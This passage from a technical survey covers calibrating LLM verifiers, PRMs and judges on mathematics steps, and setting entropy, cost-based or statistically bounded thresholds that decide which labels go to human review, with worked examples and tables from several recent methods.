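Poor calibration lowered accuracy when the scores were used as probabilities to decide how many attempts to make. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. That is seven attempts when p is 0.5 and one when p is 0.99. With uncorrected scores, Llama-3.2-1B got about one attempt per MATH500 problem and reached 22.8% accuracy. With corrected scores, it got about 41 attempts and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it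 reached with 64 attempts on every problem.

These errors are measured against how often the solver succeeds from a given step, so their size doesn't apply to step labels. A correct step scored 0.99 counts as a large overestimate if the solver usually fails from that point. The finding that a correction fitted on familiar problems can fail on harder ones probably applies to step labels too.

### A decision model tested on human step labels

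In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration against human labels of step correctness. They tested a decision model built by their own company, FuturixAI. It is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a probability for each option in a list, without writing text. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities to stop the order from influencing the result.

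The test used 16,548 labelled steps from ProcessBench. The comparison includes both a prompted judge built on the same base model and the process reward model (PRM) that Park and colleagues tested.

| Verifier | Labelled solutions used for correction | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Prompted judge | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
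| Decision model | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

A hundred labelled solutions, or roughly 490 steps, were enough to correct all three verifiers' scores to an ECE of 0.015 or less. The correction left AUROC unchanged. Afterwards, the ECEs were almost equal, but the prompted judge's Brier score was still about 40% higher than the decision model's.

The PRM's ECE of 0.012 also suggests that its large errors in the earlier study are weak evidence about its step scores. However, the two tests differ in more than their target. In this one, the solutions used for the correction came from the same problem sets as the test, which favours a simple correction.

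The AUROC of 0.972 measures how well the scores separate correct steps from faulty ones, so it isn't comparable with the 0.68 that Ye and colleagues found for CoT Entropy. Their figure measures how well entropy separates right labels from wrong ones. A verifier that labels most steps correctly will do well on the first measure even if it is as confident in its few mistakes as in its correct labels.

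Calibration was worse on problems that were hard for the model writing the solutions. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the decision model's scores to train a small language model on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. These scores were for final answers, not steps, and they averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The scores still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

They also fitted a score correction using answers to MATH problems and applied it unchanged to other kinds of answers. The second column below shows how often the decision model was right when its uncorrected score was above 0.9.

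| Kind of answer | Right when scored above 0.9 | Decision model's ECE: before → after | Prompted judge's ECE: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems (used for the fit) | 87% | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 94% | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 91% | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 76% | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
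| Computer code (MBPP+) | 74% | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

An entropy threshold of 0.47 bits would accept exactly these "correct" labels, with an error rate of 6% on general knowledge and 26% on code. The correction from MATH improved the decision model everywhere but made the prompted judge worse on all four new kinds of answer. For code, refitting on 100 labelled examples lowered the decision model's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

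### Errors from the PRM and from a change of solver

A PRM that estimates eventual success can be wrong because it learned badly or because a different model now finishes the solutions. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two:

score − q2 = (score − q1) + (q1 − q2)

Here q1 is the success rate of the model that produced the training data, and q2 is the success rate of the model now in use. If a step scores 0.85 when q1 is 0.8 and q2 is 0.5, the total error is 0.35. The process reward model (PRM) accounts for 0.05 of that, and the change from the first model to the second accounts for 0.30.

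BayesianPRM gives the process reward model 20 output heads that each score the step. A small network estimates how reliable each head is for that step and weights its score accordingly. To counter overestimation, the method multiplies each weight by exp(−score / 0.05), which strongly favours low scores. If two equally reliable heads gave 0.9 and 0.7, the final score would be 0.70 instead of 0.80.

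Qiao and colleagues tested it on problems that combine images and text. Across four benchmarks, its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for an ordinary PRM. In a second test, all the methods could learn from continuations written by the model in use:

| Correction | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 0.260 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 0.237 |
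| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 0.279 |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.126 | 0.123 |

This result comes from different material and a different PRM, and it supports Park and colleagues' finding that quantile regression works better than temperature scaling. BayesianPRM's ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.126 once it had data from the right solver, which suggests that the change of solver had caused part of the error.

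The gain was smaller when Qiao and colleagues tested the PRMs on 26,950 human labels of step correctness. BayesianPRM had an overall F1 of 62.2, compared with 59.8 for the ordinary PRM. Better estimates of eventual success seem to help only a little with finding faulty steps.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes BetaPRM, a PRM that outputs a reliability value alongside its score. Two steps can both have a score of 0.8, and so an entropy of 0.72 bits, but very different reliability values. An entropy rule based on the score alone would treat them the same. BetaPRM's scores themselves were no better calibrated in the first test by Qiao and colleagues, with an average ECE of 0.286.

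### Linear probes for judges

A user can also train a model to predict whether a label is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, did this with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the judge's internal activations at its last token. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score, using verdicts already known to be right or wrong. The judges compared pairs of whole responses rather than checking steps.

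The next table shows results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that were not in the probes' training data. Stated confidence is the number a judge outputs when prompted to rate its confidence. J1 models are versions trained specifically as judges.

| Judge | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
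| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The probes were better calibrated for every judge here, but most ranked verdicts only modestly better than chance. For Llama 70B, the probe's probabilities were fairly reliable on average, but a user could still struggle to pick out the wrong verdicts.

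On RewardBench, an easier set where the judges are usually right, the probes were too cautious. Qwen 32B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.027, compared with 0.106 for its probe. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is useful where mistakes have serious consequences. Under a fixed threshold, that caution would also send more correct labels to a person for review.

Running a probe takes about a tenth as much compute as sampling ten verdicts, but it requires access to the judge's internal states, and users may have to retrain the probe whenever the judge changes. They should apply the threshold to the probe's probability rather than to its entropy, because probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 have the same entropy, even though 0.05 means that the verdict is almost certainly wrong.

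### What recalibration does to an entropy rule

Recalibration can change which labels count as trusted under a median threshold, depending on how it changes the log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). Scores of p and 1 − p have the same entropy and differ only in the sign of L, so binary entropy depends only on |L| and falls as |L| grows.

Temperature scaling replaces L with L / T, where T is positive. This changes every |L| in the same proportion, so a median threshold still selects the same steps to trust. The labels don't change either, because L keeps its sign. *Safety-Flag* (2026) confirms this for language models that moderate content. Temperature scaling improved their calibration but did not change the error rate at each level of coverage.

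Temperature scaling changes which scores pass a fixed entropy threshold. Without scaling, scores above 0.9 or below 0.1 pass a threshold of 0.47 bits. With T = 2, the original score has to be above 0.988 or below 0.012 to pass.

Platt scaling replaces the log-odds L with aL + b, so it can shift them as well as stretch or shrink them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where b is 0. A nonzero b can change the order of the entropies, because it makes some values of |L| larger and others smaller.

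This example uses a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, the values Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted for their decision model's scores on final answers. Each cell gives the score and its entropy in bits.

| Step | Original | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 (**0.61**) | 0.70 (**0.88**) | 0.78 (0.77) |
| 2 | 0.20 (0.72) | 0.33 (0.92) | 0.12 (**0.53**) |
| 3 | 0.60 (0.97) | 0.55 (0.99) | 0.47 (1.00) |

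With three steps, the median is the middle entropy, so the rule trusts only the step with the lowest entropy, shown in bold. This is step 1 both before and after temperature scaling. After Platt scaling it is step 2, because the shift lowers the verifier's probability that step 1 is correct and raises its probability that step 2 is faulty. Platt scaling also changes the label of step 3 from "correct" to "incorrect".

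After Platt scaling, the symmetric band corresponds to an asymmetric band in the original scores. With these values and a threshold of 0.47 bits, users trust "correct" labels with original scores above 0.93 and "incorrect" labels with original scores below 0.17. This gives them the separate limits they need when one verdict is less reliable than the other.

A shift is often the right correction when the share of correct answers changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their values on answers of which 36% were right, but only 17% were right on the hard problems. If right answers still looked like right answers to the verifier, and wrong ones like wrong ones, Bayes' rule would add the same amount to the log-odds of every score:

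ln(0.17 / 0.83) − ln(0.36 / 0.64) = −1.01

A score of 0.5 would become 0.27. No temperature can make this correction, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

Users may also need to shift the log-odds if their cut-off between labels isn't 0.5. Qiao and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8 in their test on human step labels, labelling a step "correct" only if its score was higher. The doubtful labels were those with scores near 0.8, but entropy is highest at 0.5. Subtracting ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 from every log-odds moves the cut-off to 0.5, so that these labels have the highest entropy.

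Temperature scaling keeps items in the same order of confidence, with two exceptions. One is that with three or more possible verdicts, it can change which item has the most confident verdict. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example in which two items' highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, but a temperature of 3 changes them to 0.411 and 0.428, reversing their order.

The other exception concerns CoT Entropy, which averages the scores from ten critiques. Suppose all ten critiques give one step a score of 0.81. For a second step, eight give 0.99 and two give 0.05, for an average of 0.802. The first step has slightly lower entropy. If the user applies a temperature of 2 to each score before averaging, the averages become 0.67 and 0.76, so the second step has lower entropy. Applying the temperature to the average instead keeps the original order.

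The other two corrections in the comparison by Qiao and colleagues can also change which labels an entropy rule trusts. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing staircase function to the scores, and histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct steps in its bin. Both can move a score across 0.5 and give many steps the same score, so a median threshold may require choosing among tied steps. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that histogram binning consistently lowers AUROC, even though people use it to improve calibration.

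## Setting the threshold from labelled examples to limit errors

A median threshold determines how many of the verifier's labels people review, but it does not control the error rate. A user can instead choose the threshold to reflect how serious each mistake would be, or to keep errors below a limit. Both methods need labelled examples, the first to calibrate the scores and the second to count mistakes among the verifier's labels that would be accepted without review at a given threshold.

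### Thresholds from the costs of mistakes

Let a review cost c, a wrong pass cost a and a wrong flag cost b. If a step has a calibrated score p, passing it without review costs a(1 − p) on average, because it is faulty with probability 1 − p. Flagging it without review costs bp, and reviewing it costs c whatever the score. The cheapest choice is therefore to:

- pass the step if p is above 1 − c/a
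- flag it if p is below c/b
- review it in between

With c = 1, a = 20 and b = 4, the rule passes steps above 0.95 and flags steps below 0.25. At *Hard2Verify*'s rate of 16 minutes a step, a wrong pass then counts the same as losing more than five hours of expert time.

| Score | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 3.92 | 1 | Pass |
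| 0.90 | 2 | 3.6 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Review |
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.8 | 1 | Flag |

The middle band disappears once a review costs more than ab/(a + b), which is 3.33 here. The user should then review nothing and pass a step whenever its score exceeds a/(a + b), or 0.83.

A single entropy threshold always gives a band symmetric around 0.5, so it matches this rule only when a = b. If both mistakes cost 10, the cut-offs are 0.9 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.47 bits reproduces them. If wrongly passing a step costs 20 and wrongly flagging one costs 4, the pass cut-off is 0.95, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the flag cut-off is 0.25, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. With a threshold of 0.29 bits, steps scored between 0.05 and 0.25 go to a person even though flagging them would have a lower expected cost. With a threshold of 0.81 bits, a step scored 0.8 is passed at an expected cost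 of 4, when review would cost 1.

Accepting a penalty to avoid a doubtful decision is known as the reject option. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who study when a language model should withhold an answer, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. Under Chow's rule, a system withholds a decision when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold. With two verdicts and equal penalties for both kinds of error, this is equivalent to an entropy threshold.

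The calculation so far assumes reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss a tenth of the faulty steps but never reject a correct one, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p). The pass cut-off hardly changes, from 0.95 to 0.944, but the flag cut-off doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, because a person reviewing a probably faulty step might now pass it.

### Two thresholds and the value of sharp scores

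Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that no rule based on a calibrated score alone can beat two thresholds of this kind. They compare the same three costs at each score and allow the two thresholds to be at different distances from 0.5.

Their version puts the penalties on error rates instead of single mistakes. It minimises

share reviewed + λ1 × (share of faulty items passed) + λ2 × (share of correct items flagged)

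Dividing λ1 by the share of faulty items and λ2 by the share of correct items converts these weights into costs per mistake. If 5% of steps are faulty, weights of 1 and 3.8 give the costs of 20 and 4 used above. If 20% are faulty, the same weights give costs of 5 and 4.75, and the rule passes steps above 0.80 instead of 0.95. A user who considers every wrong pass equally harmful should therefore fix the cost per mistake, not the weight on the rate.

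Kiyani and colleagues also show what sharpness, or how often the scores come close to 0 or 1, is worth to the user. Under the best rule with calibrated scores, the average cost per step is

average of min{1, a(1 − p), bp}

Two calibrated verifiers judge steps of which 80% are correct. One gives every step a score of 0.8, so the user reviews everything, at a loss of 1 per step. The other scores 80% of the steps at 0.99 and the rest at 0.04. With the same losses of 20 for accepting a wrong step and 4 for rejecting a correct one, the user reviews nothing and the average loss is 0.19 per step. Sharp scores help only if they are also calibrated, and the fact-checking model in Xu's test gave almost perfectly sharp scores whether it was right or wrong.

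### Selective Strong Verification

Calibration rarely holds exactly, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that does without it. Selective Strong Verification (SSV) learns the two thresholds while it runs. The user chooses α, the largest acceptable share of faulty items passed without a check, and β, the largest acceptable share of correct items rejected without one. The algorithm treats the costly check, such as a human review, as always right. For each item it then works as follows:

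1. If the score lies between the thresholds, run the costly check.
2. If the score lies outside them, accept or reject the item without a check, except that with a small probability q the costly check runs anyway.
3. When a check finds a faulty item that scored above the pass threshold, raise that threshold by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size. When it finds a faulty item in the middle band, lower the threshold by ηα.
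4. Adjust the flag threshold in the same way, using β and the items that turn out to be correct.

Without the random checks in step 2, a pass threshold that is too low would let faulty items through undetected. Dividing by q compensates for how rarely these checks happen. With α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, one faulty item caught above the threshold raises it by 0.095, while one found in the middle band lowers it by 0.0005. These movements balance when 5% of faulty items score above the threshold.

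The proof makes no assumptions about the problems, the model that writes the solutions or the verifier, but it only limits the error rate to α plus a margin that shrinks slowly. With the settings above and 95% confidence, the margin is 43 percentage points after 1,000 faulty items and 3 points after 100,000. The observed errors were much closer to their targets than these margins suggest. On mathematics problems with both limits at 5%, the final rates ranged from 4.3% to 5.3%.

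In the mathematics test, GPT-4o-mini wrote complete solutions to problems from MATH and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. GPT-4o, rather than a person, did the costly check by comparing the final answer with the known one. On the hardest problems, SSV reached 60% accuracy with two costly checks per problem, while checking every solution reached 63.5% with 2.8.

The saving was larger on easier problems, where the scores were sharper. Their average distance from 0.5 was 0.467 on the easiest set and 0.358 on the hardest. Even on the easiest set, the scores were not well calibrated. Their Brier score was 0.089, worse than the 0.072 from giving every solution a score of 0.922, the share that were right. SSV could still hold its error limits because it sets the thresholds from the checks and doesn't rely on the scores being accurate probabilities.

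In a second test, which is closer to step judgements, GPT-4o-mini solved 4×4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program that knew the solution served as the resource-intensive check.

| Limit on both kinds of error | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Every move checked | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
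| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| No move checked | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the thresholds started at 0.95 and 0.05 and ended at 0.988 and 0.147, which have entropies of 0.09 and 0.60 bits. The algorithm moved them well away from a symmetric band because the verifier's low scores were more dependable than its high ones.

SSV limits the share of faulty items that it passes, but the error rate among trusted labels can be higher. Suppose 500 of 1,000 steps are faulty and 25 of them (5%) pass unchecked. If only 100 correct steps also pass unchecked, 25 of the 125 trusted "correct" labels (20%) are wrong.

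### Bounding the error rate among trusted labels

To limit the error rate among trusted labels, a user can measure it on a held-out set of labelled steps that were not used to train the verifier or choose the threshold. The user applies the threshold, counts how many of the verifier's trusted labels are wrong, and uses that count to estimate how high the true error rate could be.

The simplest case is when the trusted labels contain no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 trusted labels in a row being right would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So 59 trusted labels with no errors support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 labels the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff. Supporting an error rate below 1% takes 299 trusted labels with no errors.

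When the sample contains errors, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound applies the same reasoning. It is the highest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. One error raises the number of examples needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 93, two raise it to 124, and five raise it to 208.

Verifiers that are good enough often fail these tests. A verifier with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of judging 59 labelled steps without a mistake. The labelled steps must also be ones trusted under the threshold, so a strict threshold needs a large held-out set. In the earlier worked example, reaching a 5% error rate meant trusting only about 26 steps in 1,000. Finding 59 trusted steps would then require labelling about 2,300, and at a true error rate of 5%, the 59 would almost certainly include an error.

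The average error rate can also meet its limit while labels near the threshold are unreliable. If 900 trusted labels each have a 1% chance of being wrong and another 100 each have a 41% chance, the expected overall error rate is 5%, but the cost rule would have sent those 100 to a person. For the same reason, a user should test "correct" and "incorrect" labels separately when one verdict is less reliable. Splitting the 5% chance of a false assurance evenly between the two verdicts raises the requirement to 72 error-free labels for each.

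#### Trying several thresholds

The 59-label calculation holds for one threshold chosen in advance. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may pick one that did well on the labelled examples by chance. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false assurance by the number of thresholds tried. With 23 thresholds, the number of error-free labels needed for a 5% limit rises from 59 to 120.

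Lee and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the correction out. Their system, PriceCheck, decides whether to give a user a model's answer to a mathematics problem, mainly by having a model solve the problem again and checking whether the answers agree. They tested 23 rules on 15 splits of the data. With an error limit of 0.5%, uncorrected tests approved a rule on every split, but some of those rules exceeded the limit on new answers. Corrected tests approved a rule on only five splits, and none of those rules exceeded the limit.

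Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. For a 5% error limit, the sequence has to start at a threshold that trusts at least 59 labelled steps. A threshold that trusts only ten cannot pass, because ten labels without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

#### Labels that are related or wrong

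The binomial bound also assumes the labels are independent. Lee and colleagues had five models answer the same 500 problems and found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. Five answers with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey sampling. Steps from one solution are probably related too, so 59 steps from 59 problems are stronger evidence than 59 steps from ten solutions.

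A bound also cannot correct mistakes in the labelled set. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 42 solutions in *Hard2Verify* that experts had marked as entirely correct and found that five were invalid. A verifier that rightly rejected those five would have appeared to make five mistakes.

A measure can rank answers well and still have no threshold that passes. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 4.3% of the answers were wrong. Two measures of the answering model's own confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than not, but neither produced a threshold that passed at any error limit from 0.5% to 2%. PriceCheck passed on every split at a limit of 1.5% and released 76% of the answers on average.

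### Four methods with guarantees

Several recent methods build on these bounds, but they limit different quantities. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), judges choose the better of two texts, and the method limits how often trusted verdicts disagree with the majority of human annotators. When a cheap judge is not confident enough, the comparison goes to a stronger one. The method sets the confidence thresholds by fixed-sequence testing.

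It measures confidence with "simulated annotators". The judge sees a few examples of one person's preferences and gives its probabilities, then does the same for several other people, and the method averages the results. For GPT-4-turbo, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 on a set of chatbot answers.

On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method accepted 55.7% of the verdicts and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. Setting GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed error rate, without a margin for chance, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. Raising the target to 95% reduced the share of verdicts accepted to 28.9%.

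SCOPE (2026) gives the same type of guarantee for comparisons of two responses, according to *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which presents a later method by the same researchers. Of the four methods, this later one is the closest to the entropy rule. It sets a threshold on the one-pass entropy of a judge's verdict on whether an answer is right, and bounds the error among trusted verdicts with the exact binomial method. If the entropy is too high, the judge searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. If it is still too high, the case goes to a person.

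The following table gives coverage for one judge, Qwen3-14B, on answers written by Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | 10% error limit, with search | 20% error limit, with search | 20% error limit, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 86% | 35% |

At an error limit of 5%, coverage with search never exceeded 21%. On three of the four sets, the entropy threshold alone (last column) accepted only 14% to 35% of the verdicts, even when one in five could be wrong. The guarantee held throughout, but mostly because the method withheld verdicts.

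The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The researchers therefore also offer a stricter version with a Bonferroni correction.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty score to send each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. It limits the error rate over all the labels, counting those from people as correct. This limit is easier to meet than the same limit on the trusted labels alone. In the worked example for the median threshold, 13% of the trusted labels were wrong, but only 6.6% of all 1,000 labels were. If a rule trusts a fifth of the labels, a 5% limit over the whole set allows a quarter of the trusted ones to be wrong.

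Loosening the threshold for trusting the model's label over a person's can only add errors to the total across the whole set, but it can raise or lower the error rate among trusted labels. Measuring errors over the whole set therefore makes it safer to search for the loosest passing threshold without correcting for the number of thresholds tried.

On 500 MATH problems with a 5% error limit, HyPAC had an average error of 4.0% and saved 78.5% of the cost of having people answer everything. Each human answer cost the same, so people could have answered at most 21.5% of the problems. The models in this test were answering problems rather than judging steps.

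HyPAC's default bound relies on a normal approximation that works badly when errors are rare. If a labelled sample contains no mistakes, the estimated error and its spread are both 0, so the bound is 0 even with only ten examples. Zeng and colleagues also describe bounds that hold for small samples, but one based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 600 error-free labelled examples to support a 5% limit, ten times as many as the exact binomial bound needs.

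| Method | What it limits | What it assumes | Coverage in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Disagreement with the human majority among trusted verdicts | New comparisons resemble the labelled ones | 55.7% at a 10% limit |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Wrong verdicts among those trusted | Independent cases from one source; thresholds fixed in advance | 5% to 89% at a 10% limit |
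| HyPAC, by Zeng and colleagues | Wrong labels among all labels | Same source; correct human labels; a large sample for the default bound | At least 78.5% at a 5% limit |

The coverage figures come from different tasks, so they do not rank the methods.

### Protecting valid solutions

Sometimes only one kind of mistake needs a limit. When a model makes many attempts at a hard research problem, valid solutions are rare and experts will read any that look promising. Nie and colleagues therefore send every solution that passes the verifier to a person and reject the others without review. They aim to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing at most a small share of the valid ones. Under the cost rule, a wrong pass is weighted so heavily that no score is high enough to skip review.

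The OSVerify method is based on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. A model splits the solution into halves and quarters, then looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. It judges each possible error 16 times, deciding each time whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the largest number of "serious" votes that any one possible error receives.

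They set the threshold as a user would have to, taking 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam competition and allowing at most one to score above it. If the threshold actually rejected 5% of valid solutions, there would be only a 3.7% chance that one or fewer of the 100 would score above it. They then tested the threshold on solutions to other Putnam problems, using the model gpt-oss-120b.

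| Limit on valid solutions rejected | Method | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Votes on the whole solution | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | Votes on specific errors | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Votes on the whole solution | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | Votes on specific errors | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Voting on whole solutions caught nothing at the 5% limit because at least two of the 100 valid solutions received all 16 votes to reject. The cut-off therefore had to be higher than 16 votes, which no solution could reach. Unanimous votes have an entropy of 0, so an entropy threshold would not have filtered out these mistaken rejections.

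Part of the gap comes from this ceiling. When Nie and colleagues chose the best cut-off on the test set itself, whole-solution voting rejected 38% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 70%, while each lost at most 5% of the valid ones. OSVerify also uses more computation, about 187,000 tokens per solution on *Hard2Verify*. But increasing whole-solution votes from 16 to 64 did not close the gap. The share of invalid Putnam solutions caught went from 41% to 40%.

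With only 50 valid solutions in the test, two rejections are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 12%. The assurance about the 5% limit therefore comes mainly from the 100 solutions used to set the cut-off.

### When the problems change

All the bounds based on a held-out set assume that new problems resemble the labelled ones. If the new problems are harder, a threshold approved at 5% may let through far more errors, and the calculation will not reveal this. The cost rule has the same weakness because it depends on calibration. For example, the decision model that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested was much less reliable on computer code than on general knowledge at the same high scores.

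Limits on the share of faulty or correct items hold up better when only the mix changes. Consider a rule that passes 5% of faulty steps and 60% of correct steps without review:

| Share of steps that are faulty | Faulty steps passed without review | Wrong labels among trusted "correct" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |

After this change, a 5% limit would still hold for the second column but not for the third. OSVerify's guarantee covers only valid solutions, so adding many invalid ones doesn't affect it. The guarantee fails if the verifier starts to rate valid solutions as more suspicious, which might happen with long or unfamiliar proofs.

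HyPAC's limit falls between these cases. As problems get harder, more of them may have high uncertainty and go to people, which helps keep the total error within the limit. But if the models are confidently wrong on the new problems, the limit fails like the others.

Little evidence shows how large these failures are in practice. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* kept its thresholds for three months while the web pages behind its searches changed, and the error rates stayed within their limits. The questions stayed the same, so this tested the thresholds on new evidence but not on new problems. Lee and colleagues found that the mathematics checks they used also separated right from wrong answers in other problem sets and in programming, but that the rates of agreement shifted, so a user would need to measure them again.

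SSV is the only method here whose proof holds however the problems change, because it keeps checking some of the labels it would otherwise have trusted. But with the settings used earlier, it must catch two mistakes before it raises the pass threshold from 0.80 to 0.95. If it checks one in ten of those labels, about 20 faulty steps would score above the threshold before then. The error limit applies to the average over everything seen so far, so a low error rate on easy problems can offset a high one on hard problems.

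Users of a fixed threshold can also use the random checks. For each new kind of problem, they can draw 59 trusted labels at random, preferably from 59 different solutions, and have a person review them. If all 59 are right, the result supports the 5% limit for that kind of problem. At *Hard2Verify*'s rate, the review takes about 16 hours.

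## How labelling projects have reduced or replaced human review

Projects that label large amounts of machine-written mathematics rarely use a plain entropy threshold. Most have a verifier check each solution several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. They differ more in how they handle uncertain cases, which they may discard, pass to a stronger model or send to experts. Most label whole proofs, so their agreement rates may not hold for single steps.

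### DeepSeekMath-V2 checks each objection

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs and checks them. As its proofs improved, its verifier needed new training labels for harder cases. Each label covers a whole proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts assigned these labels at first. Later the researchers automated the work:

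1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof. Each lists any faults and gives a score.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, m further checks ask whether the fault is real and justifies the score. The analysis is valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If the checks confirm no fault in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
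5. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The description gives no values for n, m and k, so suppose they are 8, 5 and 2, and that six analyses find no fault while two score the proof 0 because it skips a case. The vote entropy is H(0.25) = 0.81 bits, so the proof would go to a person if the threshold were 0.47 bits. Under DeepSeek's procedure, the proof gets a 0 if the checks confirm both objections and a 1 if they reject both. It remains unresolved only if they confirm just one.

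The procedure therefore settles many disagreements that an entropy rule would pass to a reviewer. It also lets two confirmed objections outweigh six approvals, which makes sense because one real gap invalidates a proof. Oddly, it considers only the lowest score, so if three analyses give a confirmed 0.5 and a fourth gives an unconfirmed 0, the proof stays unresolved.

The approach relies on the same idea as OSVerify, that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues trained a separate model to make these checks, using analyses that experts had graded. Training the verifier with this model's feedback raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, although the checking model assigned those scores.

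In the last two training iterations, the automated procedure replaced human annotation entirely, so the researchers must have discarded the unresolved proofs. They report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no agreement rate.

The main risk is in step 4. If all the analyses share a blind spot and miss a fault, the proof gets a 1 and the verifier trains on its own mistake. Expert grading of the finished model's best proofs on contest problems offers some reassurance. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems, and each of those 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. But those proofs came from a long search with repeated corrections, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the procedure labelled ordinary proofs during training.

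### ProofVerifier audits unanimous labels

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also labels whole proofs as correct or incorrect. Each proof gets five judgements, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers keep a proof only if all five agree, meaning the vote entropy is 0.

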